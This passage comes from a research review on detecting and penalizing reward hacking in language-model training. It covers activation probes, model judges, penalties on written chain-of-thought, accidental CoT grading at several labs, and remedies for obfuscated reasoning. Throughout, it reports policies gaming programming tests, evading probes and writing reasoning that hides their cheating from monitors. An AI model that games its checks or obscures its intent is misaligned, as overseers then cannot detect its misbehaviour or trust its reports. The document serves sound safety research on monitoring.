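The probe's training data also differed. It came from programs written by policies that had already discovered the flaw, while the main probe in the later paper had learned from unrelated examples of deception. Wong and colleagues tested the more specific kind again, training a new probe on cheats from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, no policy cheated and the activations did not shift. On seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems,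 the probe again suppressed cheating, but it lost as much sensitivity as the general probe had. Developers relying on such a probe would therefore need to keep testing it even if they found no cheating.

Fel and colleagues' probe was also specific, since it had learned from the original model's own permitted and forbidden file requests. Without a penalty, their 9-billion-parameter policy was opening the forbidden file every time within ten updates. With a penalty, it almost never opened the file and solved 96 to 98 per cent of problems honestly. The original probe's balanced accuracy on recorded responses fell from 98 per cent to between 87 and 90 per cent, or to 57 per cent when gradients passed through the probe. A new probe trained on the finished policy's activations reached at least 97 per cent in every case.

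A policy could also earn full reward in the game without cheating, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. A policy that noticed this had little to gain from the file. The programming problems had no such shortcut, which may be another reason Wong and colleagues' policies kept returning to the cheat.

A probe can be trained to detect specific cheats before the policy starts using them. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had a separate language model write examples of three known ways to fool a set of programming tests, along with honest solutions. They trained their detectors on the activations that these texts produced in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, before its reinforcement learning began. They then penalized flagged passages and gave heavily flagged programs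 no reward for passing the tests.

Cheating stayed low in all three runs for 720 steps, and the policies solved more problems honestly than policies trained without a detector. An ordinary linear probe did about as well as a more elaborate detector that tracks how activations change during a response. The more elaborate detector still caught nearly all of a set of known cheats after training. In separate runs where gradients passed through the detectors, the detectors had stopped flagging the same cheats by step 720. The method needs no examples from a cheating policy, but developers must know in advance what the cheats will look like.

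### Better judges, lower thresholds and easier problems

A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted which judge would work best. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 made almost the same errors on labelled programs, with accuracies of 86 and 85 per cent, but policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems and those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 per cent. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though the researchers compared only four. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, partly because GLM 5.1 was then more easily misled by comments that justified replacing the tests.

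Easier problems reduced cheating with and without a judge. Cheating began about 70 steps later on average than on the hard set. Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the runs on easier problems to check whether these problems had only delayed cheating, and the rate of cheating hardly changed.

Occasional use of a trusted judge can also help. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty arithmetic checker with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker for one training step in ten was enough when the faulty checker had only stalled the policy's progress. When the faulty checker had made accuracy collapse, they needed the exact one for every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded but learned to combine it with correct answers.

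Wong and colleagues then applied their findings to the medical and biography settings. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones and used a more capable language model as judge. With probes, they dropped flagged responses instead of penalizing them. The table shows the change in the cheating rate, in percentage points, compared with training without a judge.

| Setting | Improved language-model judge | Improved probe |
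|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | −23.2 | −22.4 |
| Biographies | −86.2 | −9 |

In the medical setting, both methods reduced flattery to the level of policies trained without the flaw, and answer quality hardly changed. The probe did this even though, in a test before training, its new threshold caught 75 per cent of flattering answers but also flagged 48 per cent of acceptable ones. The researchers dropped flagged answers, so these false alarms wasted training data but did not penalize good answers. They chose the thresholds using labelled examples from the same task, which developers facing an unknown kind of cheating would not have.

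The original language-model judge had been almost useless in the biography setting. Before training, it flagged 29 per cent of the cheating biographies and 25 per cent of the others, and its penalty did not reduce cheating. The better judge and lower threshold suppressed cheating completely. The policies trained with them still wrote less accurately than those trained without the flaw, with 32 per cent of their claims confirmed, compared with 49 per cent for the others.

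The improved probe, which had learned from a public collection of false statements by language models, failed in the same setting. It caught 68 per cent of cheating biographies in the test before training, but only about 30 per cent as cheating spread during training. Wong and colleagues had expected easier prompts and dropped responses to help, but these changes made the results slightly worse.

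## Penalties that reach a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that is about to cheat on a programming test often writes down its plan, so the reasoning can give a judge evidence that is hard to find in the finished program. Developers can have the judge read the reasoning, the answer or both, and can also choose which of these the penalty trains. The first safety reward for Qwen3-4B required both the reasoning and the response to be safe. Wong and colleagues' policies did not reason in writing, so they could evade a judge only through their programs or their activations.

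### An accidental penalty at Google

Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. They gave it as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes there. The full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run "after thought visibility was removed", which suggests that the grader behind the penalty had been reading the reasoning along with the solution.

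During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, every 100 hacks at the start changed as follows.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
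| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of hacks rose by a quarter, but a judge that caught only those mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a tenth fewer than before. The number of hacking-related terms fell much more than the number of mentioned hacks, so the model probably used fewer such terms even when it mentioned a hack. Counting keywords would therefore have been a more misleading way to track the problem than reading the reasoning.

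In the comparison run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Google concluded that the pressure on the reasoning had caused the decline in the first run. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on two runs and covers only what the model wrote. Hacking often grows in ordinary training, so the penalty may not have caused the 26 per cent rise.

### Less cheating at first, then hidden cheating

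Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already tested such a penalty deliberately in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They had GPT-4o read the reasoning of more capable models working on programming tasks, which caught far more cheating than looking only at the models' actions and outputs. They then trained agents with a reward that included a judge's verdict on the agents' reasoning. Agents trained with light optimization were more capable and cheated less, but with heavier optimization they still cheated at a significant rate and their reasoning no longer revealed the intent.

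*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found the same sequence with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote short Python programs and received its task reward for passing two visible tests. A third, hidden test distinguished real solutions from code written only to pass the visible tests. A few examples of cheating, added before reinforcement learning, ensured that the policy would try both approaches. The judge, another copy of the same model, was given the problem and the reasoning but not the program. The policy received more reward when the judge found no sign of cheating.

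Cheating declined for about the first 400 of the 1,500 training steps and then returned. By then the policy had learned to write reasoning that fooled the judge, and only the hidden test detected the renewed cheating. A developer who stopped training at step 400 would have benefited from the penalty.

They also trained policies on two tasks where the judge became less accurate even when training included no penalty from it. In one, the checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a difficult mathematics problem. In the other, the policy translated theorems into the formal language Lean 4 and earned the reward if the translation compiled, even if it was meaningless. With the task reward alone, the policies learned to write plausible reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding the judge's penalty slowed the spread of cheating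 but made the judge even less accurate.

One explanation, from *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), is that training shapes the reasoning to help produce a well-rewarded answer. The task reward does nothing to preserve details that matter only to someone checking for cheating.

Reasoning that has become misleading can also look more complete. GPT-5.4-mini rated how fully the reasoning in the first study explained the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the mathematics task, the rating was 2.1 after training on the task reward alone and 3.3 after training with the penalty, although the penalty had made the judge less accurate. Cheating spread more slowly with the penalty, which may explain part of the difference. Readability ratings were close to 4 in every run, so they did not show that the reasoning had become misleading.

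### Losing the evidence while the behaviour stays the same

The policies in earlier sections evaded their judges by changing their output, for example to a wrong answer that the judge tended to accept. A policy that reasons in writing can keep the same cheat and change only the reasoning it writes beforehand. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs cheat, and the reasoning mentions the cheat for 180 of them. After training, the policy writes the same 200 programs but mentions the cheat for only 20. A judge that relies on the reasoning now catches 10 per cent of cheats instead of 90, while one that reads the programs does as well as before.

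A better judge of the reasoning may not help. Anwar and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy any judge can gain by reading the reasoning in addition to the prompt:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the mutual information between the reasoning and whether the answer cheats, given the prompt. It measures how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about cheating. If I is 0.005 (in natural-log units), even a perfect judge can gain at most 10 percentage points. If the policy produces the same kind of reasoning whether or not it cheats, I is zero and the reasoning provides no evidence of cheating. This limit applies only to judges that do not see the answer. A judge can still fail when I is large, because it may not be able to interpret the reasoning.

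### How a penalty on the answer changes the reasoning

Penalizing only bad answers, with the reasoning hidden from the judge as a precaution, can still make the reasoning less revealing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways this can happen. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. The reasoning also influences the answer that follows, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before answers the judge approves.

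Invented numbers illustrate the second effect. Suppose a policy takes a forbidden shortcut equally often whether or not its reasoning mentions the shortcut. The answer reveals the shortcut 60 per cent of the time when the reasoning mentions it, perhaps because the policy repeats its own words, and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. If each revealed shortcut carries a 3-point penalty, the average penalty per shortcut is 1.8 points when the reasoning mentions it and 0.9 when it doesn't. Training therefore favours reasoning that omits the shortcut, even though the judge never reads the reasoning and the policy takes just as many shortcuts.

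Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each effect. The first uses separate models to write the reasoning and the answer, so that a change in one does not carry over to the other. The second applies the penalty only to the words of the answer, while the task reward trains both parts. In the example, open and silent reasoning would then receive the same reward. Kim and Kumar did something similar when they gave SEAR's reasoning and answers separate GRPO advantages. In Drori and colleagues' experiments, the remedies gave better combinations of task performance and revealing reasoning than ordinary training. Neither remedy removes the pressure from the task reward, which was enough to make the reasoning misleading in the mathematics and Lean experiments.

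Training can also affect the reasoning even less directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning shown to human raters may affect their preferences, and a reward model trained on those preferences can pass the effect on. Developers who read the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may also, over several runs, end up keeping the models whose reasoning reveals the least.

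A KL penalty might have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a programming task and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway. The model's written reasoning matched its actions in a run without a KL penalty but not in a run with one. The KL penalty may have penalized writing down a plan to break the rules because the original model would rarely have done so, but two runs are too few to establish this.

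### Accidents in released models

Google's run did not affect a product, but similar accidents at other companies did. In 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI discovered the mistake through an automated search. It found no clear reduction in how much the models' reasoning revealed, and it kept its rule against grading reasoning. Anthropic made the same mistake in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

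Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had shown that access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well the reasoning reveals behaviour stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research accepts this as moderately strong evidence that the training did little damage, but describes a kind of damage that both tests could miss.

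The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of these, and the grader lowered the score only in those episodes. They would make up 1.5 in every 100,000 training episodes (the review's figure is ten times as high), too few to shift the averages. In a very large training run, they might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. The review gives a roughly 3 per cent chance that the model learned to leave out something of this kind.

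Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action, but the developers would have lost an early warning about the model's goals. Later models trained on this model's outputs could inherit the omission. OpenAI tested how much grading it takes to change the reasoning, and all but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. But the properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, may change at a different rate from rare remarks about goals.

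### The case for training the reasoning anyway

Redwood Research argues that companies should not focus too much on keeping penalties away from the reasoning. Training on answers and on the outputs of earlier models could plausibly do more damage than the accidental penalties did. If the reasoning is going to change anyway, developers may do better to train it deliberately to stay informative.

Anwar and colleagues did this by adding a third reward to the task reward and the judge's penalty. For each answer, it compares how likely the answer is after the policy's own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all 16 pieces of reasoning that the policy wrote for the same prompt:

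log(probability after own reasoning / average probability after the group's reasoning)

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the log of the ratio is log 4, or about 1.4. If the policy writes similar reasoning before honest and cheating answers, the two probabilities are about the same and the reward is near zero. The researchers also divide the log ratio by the length of the answer and cap the result. The method doesn't require anyone to label cheating.

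With this reward, the policy stopped cheating on the Python problems and never started cheating in mathematics, even though the judge's penalty still applied to the reasoning. In Lean, it cheated less but did not stop. On the Python and mathematics tasks, the judge ended up about as accurate as when the researchers used the true labels to reward reasoning that led the judge to the correct verdict.

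A policy could try to exploit this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers told a larger model that its grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of responses with at least two such copies rose from 3.8 to 55.1 per cent. The score rose much less, from 0.051 to 0.064. Copying helps little when most of the group gives the same answer, because that answer is then predictable from the other responses' reasoning too.

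In the later study, Anwar and colleagues used a similar reward, without a judge or a task reward, to repair a policy that had already learned to hide its cheating. They concentrated on the least informative reasoning. They also limited how much the answers following a given piece of reasoning could change, to make it harder for the policy to give its words a private meaning. The table shows the results on the Python problems.

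| Policy | Cheats | Correct programs | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Repaired, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Rewarded only for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

About 85 of every 100 programs were undetected cheats before the repair, and 17 were after it. Most of the gain came from the policy switching to reasoning that already led it to correct programs. Longer reasoning alone hardly helped the judge. The judge still missed most of the repaired policy's remaining cheats, and nobody has yet shown that the repair would last through further training.

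Exact checks are another way to train reasoning, where the subject allows them. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini as a judge of reasoning with a program that verifies each intermediate claim. The model trained against GPT-4o-mini often wrote as if thinking aloud, which suggests that the judge rewarded a questioning style and not just correct steps. The experiment concerned the quality of reasoning, and an exact check for harmful intent would be much harder to write.

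Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence no matter how developers train it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining improved how well OpenAI's models solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write in it. They expect both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for it did not yet exist.
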